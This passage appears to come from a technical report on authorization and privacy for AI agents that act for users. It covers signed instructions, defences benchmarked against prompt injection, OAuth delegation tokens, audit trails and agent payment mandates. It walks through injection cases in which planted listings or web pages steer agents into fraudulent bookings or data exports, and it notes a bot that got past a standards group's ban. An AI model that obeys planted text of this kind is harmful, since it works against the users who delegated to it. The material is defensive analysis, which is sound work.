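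Signatures complement planning because they identify the text that may determine the plan. In *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026), a program separates the signed part of the input from everything else. The signed part contains templates for permitted actions, including limits on their details, and a gate blocks any action that doesn't match a template. Unsigned text can't authorize anything, wherever it appears. The paper proves that an attacker can't get an unauthorized action through the gate without forging a signature or breaking the hash function. Such a gate would have stopped the edited "constitution" from giving Ash new powers, but the edits could still have influenced actions that Chris had already approved.

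Planning first is difficult when the right next step depends on what the agent reads. If Maya asks her agent to answer her urgent emails, it can't plan what to do until it has read them. *ActGuard* (2026) points out that restricting the agent's tools too early may block legitimate steps later in such a task.

One way around this is to ask the owner when it matters. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) specifies software that labels every piece of text with its channel, sender and device. A summary of three emails inherits the labels of all three. The owner can issue an approval that contains a digest, a one-time number, an expiry time and the issuer's identity, so that nobody can use it twice. The paper gives a precise specification and a proof, but no measurements.

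### How well these defences work

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, tested a system called AuthGraph. Its planner receives only the user's request and a list of available tools, then lists which tools the task should need and where each important value must come from. In their example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel, and a compromised hotel listing supplies a fraudulent flight code. The plan requires flight codes to come from the flight search, so AuthGraph blocks the booking.

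They compared AuthGraph with other defences on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 attack scenarios in banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent has to adapt as it goes. Two of the other defences, Progent and CaMeL, also check actions outside the model. Progent applies rules to each tool call, and CaMeL runs a program written before the agent reads untrusted data. The results below are for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with task completion measured in runs without an attack.

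| Defence | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% |
| Progent | 2% | 76% | 2% | 7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% |

CaMeL had a 0% attack rate on AgentDyn, but this is less impressive because it also completed none of the tasks. AuthGraph does better because its planner can mark steps after which the agent may plan again, using only tools from a preset list. But it can't detect false data from the correct source. If someone corrupts the flight search itself, a false flight code passes the check. AuthGraph would also miss a wrong price that Maya's agent got from a seller's page.

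Attackers can also adapt to a defence, and tests that use a fixed set of attacks don't measure this. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against adaptive attacks. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five of them had kept the success rate of the benchmark's fixed attacks close to zero, but only Progent did the same against the adaptive attacks.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent separately on a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. They took the first eight tasks in each of three areas of AgentDojo and repeated the experiment three times. Progent reduced the average rate of successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to mislead the language model that writes Progent's rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The researchers caution that this attack may have been weak, since disguising the instruction may also have made the agent less likely to follow it. Progent also reduced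 the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

These results favour checks outside the model, though the evidence from adaptive attacks comes largely from one system. Narisetty and colleagues contrast this evidence with an earlier study, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve defences that train the model or filter its text.

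### What a proof can guarantee

Mathematical proofs can cover attacks that nobody has tried, but only under stated assumptions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys planted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker who plants text can distinguish two private values only when he could also distinguish them by dealing with the twin. If Maya wants her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, the definition doesn't count that disclosure as a leak.

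Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if, before it first reads untrusted text, software permanently withdraws every tool that an attacker could misuse through planted text. The result holds for any plan, but it assumes that each planted instruction causes a single call and that the attacker can't observe timing. Dongol also used the proof checker Isabelle/HOL to analyse 25 small example agents.

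The wording of an approval affects what an attacker can do with it. Suppose Maya approves a reply to an email, and her agent's software records this as permission to send one message. A planted instruction can make the agent send her private data first, which uses up the permission, so her own reply fails. If the software instead records the exact recipient and text, only the approved message can go out. Signed payment orders apply the same idea to purchases. An attacker who can see when the message is sent may still learn something, because it goes out early if a planted instruction makes the agent try to send private data that happens to match the approved text.

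The definition covers leaks, but Dongol leaves out attacks that make an agent act wrongly without revealing anything, so an agent that buys Maya the wrong ticket could still count as secure. An agent whose software blocks every action could too, so developers also have to test whether the agent finishes its tasks.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a permission check which ignores both the content and the quantity of data can't prevent leaks to a destination that is authorized and visible to outsiders. Maya's agent has to send an order to the seller, so a rule that only permits contact with the seller can't stop the agent from putting her home address in the comments field. To prevent that, software would have to inspect the order or restrict it to a few fixed fields.

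### When language models run the check themselves

All these designs assume that ordinary code performs the security checks. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) tested leaving the procedure to the language models. The experiment used two separate organizations with two agents each. Every agent had a decentralized identifier (a long-lived identifier whose public key anyone can look up in a shared ledger) and a digital wallet containing its private key and credentials.

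The models couldn't compute signatures, so they called tools to create and verify them. But the models decided what to send, which tool to use and when to move on, following plain-language steps in their instructions. In two of the three procedures, a new agent and a credential-issuing agent from the same organization had to authenticate each other before the new agent received a credential. In the third, agents from the two organizations authenticated each other. One organization used LangChain, a software framework for building agents, and the other used AutoGen, a rival framework.

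The team tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the smaller "mini" version of each. Each model ran the first two procedures 100 times each and the third 10 times. GPT-4.1 agents completed the AutoGen procedure and the one between organizations in nearly every run. They rarely completed the LangChain procedure, although their instructions were largely the same. One cause was a difference in how the two frameworks connected the tools to the model.

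Other failures came from the models. Some agents asked again for data they already had. Others authenticated but then waited indefinitely instead of requesting the credential. Models also left out a field or misspelled a name when passing credentials along, which made the signature check fail. The cryptography was working correctly, since the check rejects any altered credential, whether the change was accidental or deliberate.

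One run out of more than 800 ended in a security failure. The agents' instructions required authentication in both directions, but one agent failed to authenticate, both agreed that one direction was enough, and the issuer handed over the credential. This failure rate is low, but the experiment measured reliability and included no attacker trying to persuade the agents to skip a step, and an attacker could try many times.

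Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues caution that their results depend heavily on their implementation and don't show that models can never run such procedures. Newer models would probably complete more of the runs. Still, there is little reason to use a model for this. A programmer can write code that issues the credential only if both signature checks succeed, and nothing said in a conversation can change that condition. Code can also check the wrong thing, as OpenClaw's allowlist did when it compared display names, but a developer can find that error and fix it for every user.

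The team plans to have ordinary code pass the credentials between agents and tools. The model would still start conversations, interpret claims written in free text, and decide whether the owner's privacy rules allow it to share a credential. Code also needs to limit that last decision, because planted text might cause the model to show Maya's proof of residence to a site that doesn't need it.

### What signatures reveal

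Anyone who checks Maya's signature needs her public key, and a key that she uses everywhere links her records just as a stable user ID does. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues note that decentralized identifiers have the same weakness, even though the ledger entries contain no personal attributes. Using a separate key for each agent avoids the problem. The sellers don't need to see her signature on the instruction, since her agent's software can check it and give them another proof that the order is valid.

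A signature also makes a request harder to deny. If a signed instruction leaks, a stranger can use Maya's public key to confirm that her private key signed those exact words. HMAC is more private. Maya and her agent share a secret, so her agent can check that an instruction came from her, but the code proves nothing to outsiders because either of them could have produced it.

The record of derived instructions can reveal even more. In Rajagopalan and Rao's design, each derived prompt includes the full text of the original request. Suppose Maya writes, "My chemotherapy is on Thursday, so find me a concert on Wednesday." The records of the search, the order and the payment then all include that sentence, so anyone who can read one of them learns about her treatment. Unlike a receipt, the records also show what she considered and rejected.

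The software could store a salted hash of the request instead of its text. A checker could still confirm that every step refers to the same request, and Maya could reveal the wording later if there were a dispute. But a model with only the hash could not compare each step with her original words to look for drift. Her agent could instead make that comparison on her own device and send the services only the permissions they need.

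Revocation can also compromise Maya's privacy. *HDP* (2026), which proposes signed records of what a person has delegated, describes a rival protocol that requires agents to contact a central registry before every action. The registry could then track her agents, much as the city could track her proof of residence. *HDP* instead uses short-lived tokens tied to a session, so agents don't have to contact a registry. However, if Maya changes her mind, a token she has already issued may keep working until it expires.

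## Delegation through login systems

Maya's agent can check her signature, but a ticket seller or calendar service has no record of her key and identifies her by her account instead. Most of these services can already give software access to an account without the owner's password, using a standard called OAuth. Anyone who has let an app read their calendar has probably used it. The identity consultant Heather Flanagan (2026) notes in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the standard is nearly twenty years old.

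### How OAuth and OpenID Connect work

Suppose Maya's agent needs to check that she is free on the night of the concert. OAuth 2.0, the version in general use, involves four parties: Maya, her agent (the "client"), the authorization server that runs the login page, and the resource server that holds her calendar. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The agent sends Maya's browser to the authorization server with the agent's client ID and the scope it wants, such as permission to read her calendar.
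2. Maya logs in on the server's own page and approves the request, so the agent never sees her password.
3. The server sends her browser back to the agent with a code that works only once.
4. The agent returns the code to the server and receives an access token.
5. The agent includes this token in each request to the calendar service, which checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the request.

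Access tokens usually expire quickly, but the agent may also receive a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens while Maya is offline. She can withdraw the agent's access without changing her password or affecting her other apps.

OAuth handles authorization. An access token lets the agent read a calendar but isn't meant to identify Maya. OpenID Connect adds authentication, and "Sign in with Google" buttons rely on it. After Maya logs in, the company running the login, the OpenID provider, issues an ID token, which is a signed statement containing the provider's name, an identifier for Maya, the service it is for and an expiry time. A shop that trusts the provider can check the signature and treat her as logged in.

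Agent developers have largely built on these two standards. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools, uses OAuth as its main method of authorizing agents, as Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note in the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The protocol's July 2026 version refined how it uses both standards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*.

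### Whose name is on the request

OAuth keeps Maya's password away from her agent, but the agent's actions can still look like hers. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), an article on a security blog, describes an agent that uses an employee's OAuth token to work with a customer database. A web page tricks the agent into exporting the customer list at two in the morning. The logs show a legitimate export by the employee, with nothing to indicate that a machine did it.

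The authorization server has the agent's client ID, but an ID that covers a whole product can't distinguish Maya's agent from the thousands of other copies people are running.

A later standard, RFC 8693, lets one token name both the person and the agent. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, released it in January 2020. The agent sends the authorization server a token that represents Maya and another that represents itself, and asks to exchange them for a new one. A simplified result might look like this, with explanations on the right:

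```
{
  "iss": "example-login",               the server that issued the token
  "sub": "maya-7f3a",                   the subject: the person who delegated
  "act": { "sub": "ticket-agent-52" },  the actor: the agent making the request
  "aud": "example-tickets",             the only service that should accept it
  "scope": "orders:create",             what the agent may do
  "exp": 1796472900                     expiry: 12:15 UTC, 5 December 2026
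}
```

If the server left out the "act" field, the seller would see only Maya. With it, the seller can log the agent separately, apply different rules to agents, or block one that misbehaves without locking Maya out.

When an agent hands part of a task to another agent, the new token can contain one "act" field inside another. The outer field identifies the agent making the request, and the inner ones identify earlier agents. RFC 8693 treats this history as informational and doesn't require the second agent to have less authority than the first.

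### A separate token for the delegation

South and colleagues extend OpenID Connect so that Maya can delegate to a particular agent and sign the delegation herself. She logs in to her provider and registers the agent there, which a vendor's software could do automatically when she creates it. The agent can then present three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the ordinary one from the provider, with information about Maya.
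- The agent-ID token identifies the agent. It can also describe the agent's abilities, known limitations and connections to other AI systems.
- The delegation token authorizes this agent to act for this user. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by including their hashes, and sets out the agent's permissions and an expiry time. It may also include an address where services can check for revocation.

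A service verifies the first two tokens, then checks that the delegation token refers to them, has Maya's signature and covers the request. If someone attached her delegation to another agent's ID, the hashes wouldn't match.

Maya's signature makes this different from an RFC 8693 token, which only the authorization server has to sign. A hacked server could issue an RFC 8693 token for a delegation she never made, but it could not forge her signature. This helps only if services get her public key from somewhere the hacker doesn't control. If they get it from the provider that runs the server, her signature adds little protection.

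The agent-ID token can also help prevent mistakes that happen when a service doesn't know an agent's limitations. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as able to do whatever a doctor can. The agent handles only text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video assessment in the patient's records, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat it adds. If the agent had presented a token listing its limitations, the portal could have sent the video to a person for review.

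This framework requires more work from users. Maya may have to log in separately for each service her agent uses, much as people do when setting up a new email program. The agent could skip these logins and present its delegation token directly, but services would then lose some assurance that the token is fresh.

### Why South and colleagues want structured limits

A person can limit an agent to certain tasks, such as drafting a financial report, or to certain resources, such as specific files, accounts and tools. South and colleagues argue that resource limits should be the basic protection, written in a structured language that ordinary software can enforce. Plain-language instructions can add detail, but they shouldn't be the only safeguard.

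One argument for restricting which resources an agent can access, rather than relying on written instructions alone, is that instructions can be ambiguous. People disagree about what counts as "sensitive data" or a "private email", and two sensible instructions can conflict in a situation their author didn't foresee, leaving the language model to guess. Resources are easier to list, and if a folder is read-only, the file system can reject every attempt to change it, even if planted text has misled the model.

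Limiting which resources an agent can access also rules out many tasks that nobody thought to forbid. If Maya's agent can't access her savings account, she doesn't need to list all the ways it might waste the money.

South and colleagues acknowledge that structured rules work poorly for open-ended tasks, grow long and need rewriting for each system. They therefore suggest that people write what they want in plain language and let a model translate it into structured rules. In their example, a user allows an agent to work on directories about "projectAlpha" but not on financial folders. The model lists the directories the agent may use and denies it access to one called "financials2023". The user reviews the rules before they take effect.

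The translation is the weak point, because a model can get it wrong and a user may not notice one bad line in a long policy. An attacker who can influence the model during translation might get it to write rules that allow too much. Rules can also become outdated, for instance when a colleague adds a financial folder that the list doesn't cover. South and colleagues leave testing the reliability of these translations to future work.

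Someone can find and correct a bad rule, as with other errors in code. In Maya's case, "one ticket, no more than €60, from these two sellers" translates easily into a rule, but the model still has to judge what counts as "a good seat" because that is harder to translate.

### What later specifications add

Many people are now proposing extensions to OAuth for agents. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) combines several existing OAuth extensions. Its main component is a delegation server, which issues tokens to agents and can cancel them. The document is an individual draft from July 2026, not an adopted standard. Sweeney counts several dozen other drafts on agent identity or delegation.

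To protect against theft, Sweeney's tokens contain a hash of the agent's public key, and the agent must sign a fresh proof for each request with the matching private key. The proof covers the type of request and the address it goes to, so a thief can't reuse it elsewhere. The proof doesn't help against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent will sign for the attacker.

The draft also replaces broad scopes with detailed permissions. An ordinary scope might give an agent access to all of a user's Google Drive. Sweeney's example lets the agent list and open files in one folder until a set time, with at most ten calls and 10 MB per response.

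As with authenticated prompts, an agent can only narrow permissions when it passes work on, and here the delegation server checks this. Maya's agent could let a sub-agent search for tickets but not order them. But two sub-agents with limits of €59 each would both satisfy this rule and could together spend €118, so the server also has to count their combined spending against Maya's original €60 limit.

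When the server that issues tokens checks each step of a delegation, other organizations have to trust its checks. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), another IETF draft, points out that often only the issuer's own policy prevents a later agent from gaining authority, and that a service in another organization can't verify from the token that the policy was followed.

Sweeney also addresses chain splicing, a flaw in RFC 8693 that was reported to the IETF's OAuth group in February 2026. Suppose a compromised booking agent works for both Maya and Tom. It takes a token representing Maya from one job and a token representing Tom's agent from the other, and submits them together. The server may then issue a properly signed token that lets Tom's agent act for Maya, although she never agreed to this. To prevent this, Sweeney's server signs a receipt for every handover, and each receipt identifies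 both tokens, both agents and the permissions. A checker can follow the receipts back to Maya's original consent.

Many services don't support delegation tokens. For these, the delegation server keeps Maya's ordinary OAuth tokens in a vault, makes the request itself and passes only the answer to the agent. A hijacked agent therefore can't leak the tokens, though it can still misuse its permissions. The vault is also an attractive target for attackers because it holds the tokens for all her services.

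When a user revokes a delegation, the server must cancel the delegation's token within one second and every token derived from it within five. Tokens last an hour at most, and Sweeney recommends fifteen minutes.

The draft recommends limiting chains to five delegations because long chains are harder to revoke and audit. Alan Karp, a computer scientist who has worked on delegation for decades, opposes such limits. In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, he describes someone who can read and update a database but has reached the delegation limit. She wants to search the database with a program she doesn't fully trust, but the limit prevents her from giving it read-only access. She may instead give it her own credential, which lets the program change the data in her name.

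Sweeney's signed proofs make sharing a credential harder, but she could still forward the program's requests as her own. Karp would rather have systems ask people not to delegate, record their reasons when they do, and adjust the policy. That approach seems better suited to a company with unpredictable workflows than to a ticket purchase, which should rarely need five agents.

### What the login provider and the services learn

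An OpenID provider takes part in each login, so it can record which services Maya's agents use and when. South and colleagues warn that it could build detailed profiles, especially if it required services to share their logs. A seller can check a token's signature without contacting the provider, but this doesn't hide the sale from a provider that put the seller's name in the token.

South and colleagues suggest that AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could act as OpenID providers for their own agents. A company that runs Maya's agent on its servers can already see which sites the agent visits, so acting as the provider may reveal little more to it. With a separate provider, a second company would see where the agent logs in. If Maya runs the agent on her own computer, any outside provider learns which sites it logs in to, which no single company knew before.

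Sweeney's delegation server has access to even more information, because Maya's appointments pass through it when it fetches her calendar for the agent. Some rival drafts let an agent narrow a token's permissions offline, and services can verify the result with the original issuer's key. Sweeney instead keeps the server involved at every step so that it can revoke tokens immediately, which has the same privacy drawback as a central registry.

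If the "sub" field contains "maya-7f3a" everywhere, it links Maya's records at a ticket seller and a pharmacy, as any stable user ID would. OpenID Connect lets a provider give each service a different identifier for the same person. One way to compute it is

identifier = H(service ‖ account ‖ secret)

where the provider keeps the secret to itself. The seller gets the same value whenever Maya returns, and the pharmacy gets an unrelated one. This suits the one-ticket rule, except that Maya could still open a second account.

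Separate identifiers work only if nothing else in the exchange links the records. The seller and the pharmacy could still match Maya's records by her email address, her card number or, if "ticket-agent-52" works only for her, the agent's identifier. In South and colleagues' framework, they could also match the hash of her ID token if her agent used the same delegation token at both. Sweeney recommends that agents create a new key pair for each session, which removes one of these links. The provider can still connect all of Maya's identifiers, because it created them.

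A delegation can also reveal why a person wants something. South and colleagues suggest that the token could include a summary of the agent's goal, so that a service can direct the agent to the right place. Flanagan's later article, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), describes the risk. A person might ask an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. That request would reveal much more about her than her visits to airline websites would.

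Structured permissions reveal less than a written goal, but they can still reveal private information. If Maya's token shows the seller that her agent may spend €60, the seller knows it can charge €60 for a €50 ticket. Her payment firm could enforce the limit without showing it to the seller.

South and colleagues also consider replacing provider-issued tokens with selective-disclosure credentials that Maya holds herself, so that no provider has to take part. But OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for renewing and revoking tokens and for restricting them to one recipient. The researchers expect systems to combine the two approaches, at least at first.

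### Responsibility without names

The full history of a delegation can expose everyone in it. At the end of March 2026, Siri Dalugoda presented HDP, the proposal for signed delegation records, to the W3C's Credentials Community Group. Sankarshan Mukhopadhyay, a member of the group's mailing list, asked whether an agent could show only part of that history when a service needs only proof of authorization.

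Karp (2026) replied that people could delegate to opaque identifiers, which mean nothing to outsiders. Suppose Maya's agent hires a booking firm, whose software hires a payment agent. The delegation chain lists the payment agent as X9. The booking firm knows who X9 is and can hold it responsible for a mistake. Maya's agent can in turn hold the booking firm responsible. The seller doesn't need to know any of their names.

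Karp added that revocation requires more information than proof of authorization does. If Maya's agent dismisses the booking firm, services must stop accepting X9 but continue to accept her other helpers. To do this, they must know that X9's authority came through the booking firm. Services therefore need to see the links between identifiers, even if the identifiers themselves are meaningless.

Mukhopadhyay (2026) then asked what must be preserved when an agent hides part of the chain. Each delegation may come with obligations as well as permissions. For example, the booking firm might have to delete Maya's address after the concert and require anyone it hires to do the same. If only the chain records that duty, hiding the chain could prevent others from tracing who is responsible for it. Mukhopadhyay wanted others to be able to verify such obligations without seeing any names.

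A participant called Morrow (2026) distinguished two kinds of check. A service deciding whether to honour a request needs only proof that a valid delegation covers it, which a zero-knowledge proof could provide. An auditor reconstructing who authorized what needs the full delegation chain. The distinction is sound, although Morrow was a bot. It had got past the group's ban on bots, according to the minutes of 7 April 2026. The group bans bots so that it can attribute every message to a person.

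In an earlier exchange, Morrow argued that an agent might change between receiving a delegation and using it, for instance after a model upgrade. Karp answered that people's behaviour changes too, but a person remains the same person, while an agent can keep its identity after someone replaces its model with a different one. Karp therefore placed trust in the human who gave the agent its task. Sweeney's draft supports this view, because the agent supplies its own model name and its credential stays valid if the operator swaps the model.

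Karp's approach depends on each delegator keeping records and acting on complaints. If the booking firm closes or refuses to identify X9, a complaint can't be traced any further. Maya can still blame the firm she hired, but an injured stranger may have nobody to pursue.

A delegator can also keep control by forwarding requests itself, an arrangement that Karp calls a "caretaker" and traces to the 1970s. Maya's agent would forward the booking firm's requests to the seller, and could revoke the firm's access by stopping. The seller would never deal with the firm directly, but Maya's agent would see every request the firm made to the seller.

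### The dispute over audit trails

People who want fuller records point to what investigators need after something goes wrong. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, proposed that the IETF develop common audit records for agents so that investigators can establish who initiated an action, under which authority, and how permissions changed. A related draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), is meant to let them reconstruct the full chain from the user's intent to the action.

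In July, the IETF declined the first request for a session on the proposal, but it held one at its November meeting in San Francisco. The session was exploratory, the kind the IETF uses to decide whether to form a working group. The agenda allotted half an hour for open discussion of scope and charter, and included privacy in a ten-minute overview of the architecture.

The OpenID Foundation's 2025 white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, also favours traceable delegation. According to Darinor, it recommends that agents act under delegated authority instead of impersonating users. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which lists the paper among its work on agents, says that audit mechanisms can let agents flourish "without sacrificing privacy". The effect on privacy depends on what the audit records contain and who can read them.

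NIST's concept paper puts more emphasis on identifying users. In it, Booth and colleagues propose linking specific user identities to agents to maintain accountability. They ask how to make logs tamper-proof and how to achieve non-repudiation, meaning that a person can't credibly deny authorizing an action. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 responses and that NIST is planning a demonstration project.

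That project will initially cover agents inside organizations. An employer already knows who its staff are and has good reason to record which of them authorized a payment. Maya has no such relationship with a ticket seller. NIST may later consider agents that work for individuals, but a workplace design could expose far more about Maya if companies reused it for shopping.

Flanagan attended the November meeting and agrees that liability may be the strongest reason to identify agents. If an agent exceeds its budget or buys something its owner forbade, someone has to work out who should pay. But she points out that a service can establish an agent's authority without knowing who granted it, and that knowing which software sent a request does little to help the service decide whether to allow it. She worries that information exchanged to build trust in an agent could let services track its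 owner across different parts of the owner's life. An agent's activity might show that its owner has a disability or is looking for a new job or affordable housing.

Much of this conflict comes from asking the seller to keep records that only an investigator would need. The seller could store Maya's per-service identifier, the permission it checked and the order. If a dispute arose, the provider could connect the identifier to her account. This would keep her name out of the seller's database, but the provider could link her to her records at every service where she uses its login, and she would have to trust it to refuse improper requests to do so.

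## Signed payment orders and fresh confirmation

A login token can show a ticket seller that Maya's agent may place orders, but not that she agreed to pay €58 for a particular ticket. Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to provide evidence of that agreement. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association that develops passkey standards (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

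The current version of AP2, 0.2, assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so its *Security and Privacy Considerations* lists every agent as a potential attacker. Protection has to come from signed documents, called mandates, that are checked by ordinary code.

### What Maya signs

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers what Maya is buying and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to her payment firm, the card network if there is one, and the company that processes the seller's payments.

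If Maya is present, the purchase works like this:

1. Her agent fills a cart, and the seller signs a checkout document with the ticket, price and terms.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and includes a hash of the signed checkout in each.
3. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code, shows Maya the purchase. She approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
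4. The agent sends the payment mandate to her payment firm, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the seller. The seller and its payment processor make their own checks and return signed receipts.

The hash ties her signature to the purchase. It appears under a different name in each mandate:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = H(checkout document signed by the seller)

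If the seller raises the price from €58 to €68 after Maya approves, the new checkout has a different hash and her mandates no longer match it. For the same reason, a thief who copies her payment mandate can't use it for another cart.

The payment firm receives the hash but not the name of the concert. AP2 requires fresh randomness in the seller's signature or in the checkout itself. This randomness works like a salt and keeps the firm from guessing the name.

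AP2 allows two kinds of signing key. An issuer such as a bank can give Maya a credential with her own key, or the company that provides her agent can sign with its key after she approves a purchase. In the second case, sellers see the same key for all of the company's customers, which makes it harder to recognize Maya, but sellers have to trust the company not to sign purchases she never approved.

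### Buying while Maya is away

Suppose the tickets go on sale on Friday morning, when Maya is at work. She can sign two "open" mandates in advance, which set limits instead of naming a final purchase. The main fields, as defined in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, might look like this:

| Open mandate | Field | Maya's value | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | `checkout.line_items` | The ID of the residents' ticket, quantity 1 | Rules out other concerts and extra tickets |
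| Checkout | `checkout.allowed_merchants` | Sellers A and B | Rules out other sellers |
| Payment | `payment.amount_range` | EUR, maximum 6000 | Sets the €60 cap, in cents |
| Payment | `payment.allowed_payees` | Sellers A and B | Controls who may receive the money |
| Payment | `payment.allowed_payment_instruments` | Her debit card | Rules out her other cards |
| Payment | `payment.reference` | Hash of the open checkout mandate | Ties the money to this shopping task |
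| Both | `cnf` | Her agent's public key | Prevents anyone else from using the mandate |
| Both | `exp` | Friday, 18:00 | Ends the authority |

When the agent finds a €58 ticket at seller B, it creates two "closed" mandates and signs them with its own key. The closed payment mandate lists seller B as the payee, 5800 cents as the amount and Maya's debit card as the payment method, and it contains the hash of seller B's checkout. Each closed mandate also contains a hash that ties it to what Maya signed. The seller checks the ticket and quantity against her limits, and the payment firm checks the amount, payee and card.

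This would stop the planted listing that tricked Maya's agent into buying a €59 ticket to the wrong concert, because that ticket has a different ID. But the agent wrote the mandate that Maya signed, and AP2 matches items by ID alone. A manipulated agent could put the right concert's title next to the wrong ticket's ID. If the trusted surface showed only the title, Maya would have no reason to object.

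The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one program wrote 6000 to mean €60 and another read it as €6,000, Maya's cap would be 100 times too high.

AP2 has no standard field for a residents' discount. Developers can define new limits, but a program that doesn't recognize a limit must treat it as failed. Maya would still have to prove her residence separately. The quantity field doesn't enforce the seller's one-ticket rule either, because Maya could sign another mandate tomorrow.

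The mandates reveal less than the login tokens described earlier. The agent uses salted hashes to show seller B its own entry on the list while hiding seller A's, and the trusted surface can add decoy hashes to hide the number of entries. The €60 cap is in the payment mandate, so seller B doesn't need to see it, but a seller that processes its own payments would need to.

The shared hash also lets the seller and the payment firm combine their records. In AP2, this is meant for disputes, but the protocol leaves other sharing to the companies' agreements.

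### Using a mandate twice

A genuine, unaltered mandate can still cause harm if it is used more than once. An agent whose order times out may send it again and buy two tickets. An attacker may also copy a mandate from a company's debugging logs and reuse it. Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay studied such replays in an earlier version of AP2 and found that the specification didn't require anyone to keep track of which mandates an agent had already used (*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, 2026).

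They propose a program between the agent and the seller that makes two additional checks. For the first, each mandate contains a hash of its intended context:

context hash = SHA256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

The program recomputes the hash from the incoming request and rejects the mandate if the two hashes differ. Each mandate also contains a nonce. The program looks it up and marks it as used in one indivisible step, so two copies that arrive together can't both pass.

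Lan and colleagues tested this in a simulation with a mock seller. The full system stopped all of the attacks, while a baseline that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none. There were no false alarms in the 5,000-attempt test that reports them. Nonces alone stopped repeated orders to the same seller but not mandates redirected elsewhere. The context check alone stopped redirected mandates but not repeated orders to the same seller. Verification took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second.

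The detection rates are less informative than they look because the baseline deliberately lacked both checks and the attacks were the ones the checks were built to catch. The speed results are more useful because they suggest that delay is no reason to omit the checks. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that neither check helps if planted text leads the agent to use a fresh mandate for the wrong purchase.

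Version 0.2 of AP2 ties mandates more tightly to one checkout, but an agent could still sign two closed mandates under the same open mandate. Maya's agent might buy a €58 ticket from seller A and another from seller B. A nonce in each closed mandate would not prevent this, because the agent can choose a new nonce each time.

AP2 forbids agents to do this and requires them to wait for a signed rejection before trying again. Payment firms and networks may reject the second mandate, but AP2 doesn't require them to. This gap is strange because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. Maya's payment firm is best placed to close it, since it sees both payments. It would have to keep a record of her open mandate until Friday evening, much longer than the 60 seconds for which Lan and colleagues' program keeps a nonce.

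*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the payments company ChainIT, points out that two simultaneous requests can defeat a spending limit across several purchases if both are checked against the same balance. If Maya has €60 left, two €58 payments could both be approved. The paper's design prevents this by reserving the money for each payment before authorizing it.

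### What Mastercard's and Visa's systems reveal

Mastercard and Visa have their own specifications for purchases by agents. Mastercard's is a draft that resembles AP2, and the FIDO Alliance is basing a common standard on AP2 and Mastercard's draft. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps merchants recognize agents that Visa has approved.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) uses a chain of signed credentials. Maya's card provider issues a credential that lasts about a year and contains her email address, the last four digits of her card and her device's public key. Her device signs her limits, which can last up to 30 days. When the agent buys something, it signs the payment details for the network and the checkout details for the merchant.

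This hides the concert's name from the network. But if Maya has only one such credential, merchants could use her device's public key to link her purchases for a year, even if they never see her email address.

Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes a system in which an approved agent signs each request to a merchant. Visa says the request can also indicate which product the agent is interested in and whether its user has an account or has dealt with the merchant before. Visa's *From bot to buyer* presents this as a benefit because the merchant can treat the user as logged in. But the merchant may then also learn which products Maya considered and rejected.

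| Party | Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The final checkout, the limits it has to check, and a key that may identify a returning buyer | Which agent is visiting, the product it wants, whether the user is a known customer, and sometimes payment data |
| Agent's operator, if it hosts the agent | The user's limits, the checkout and the payment details | The products viewed, the customer data it passes on, and any payment data it carries |
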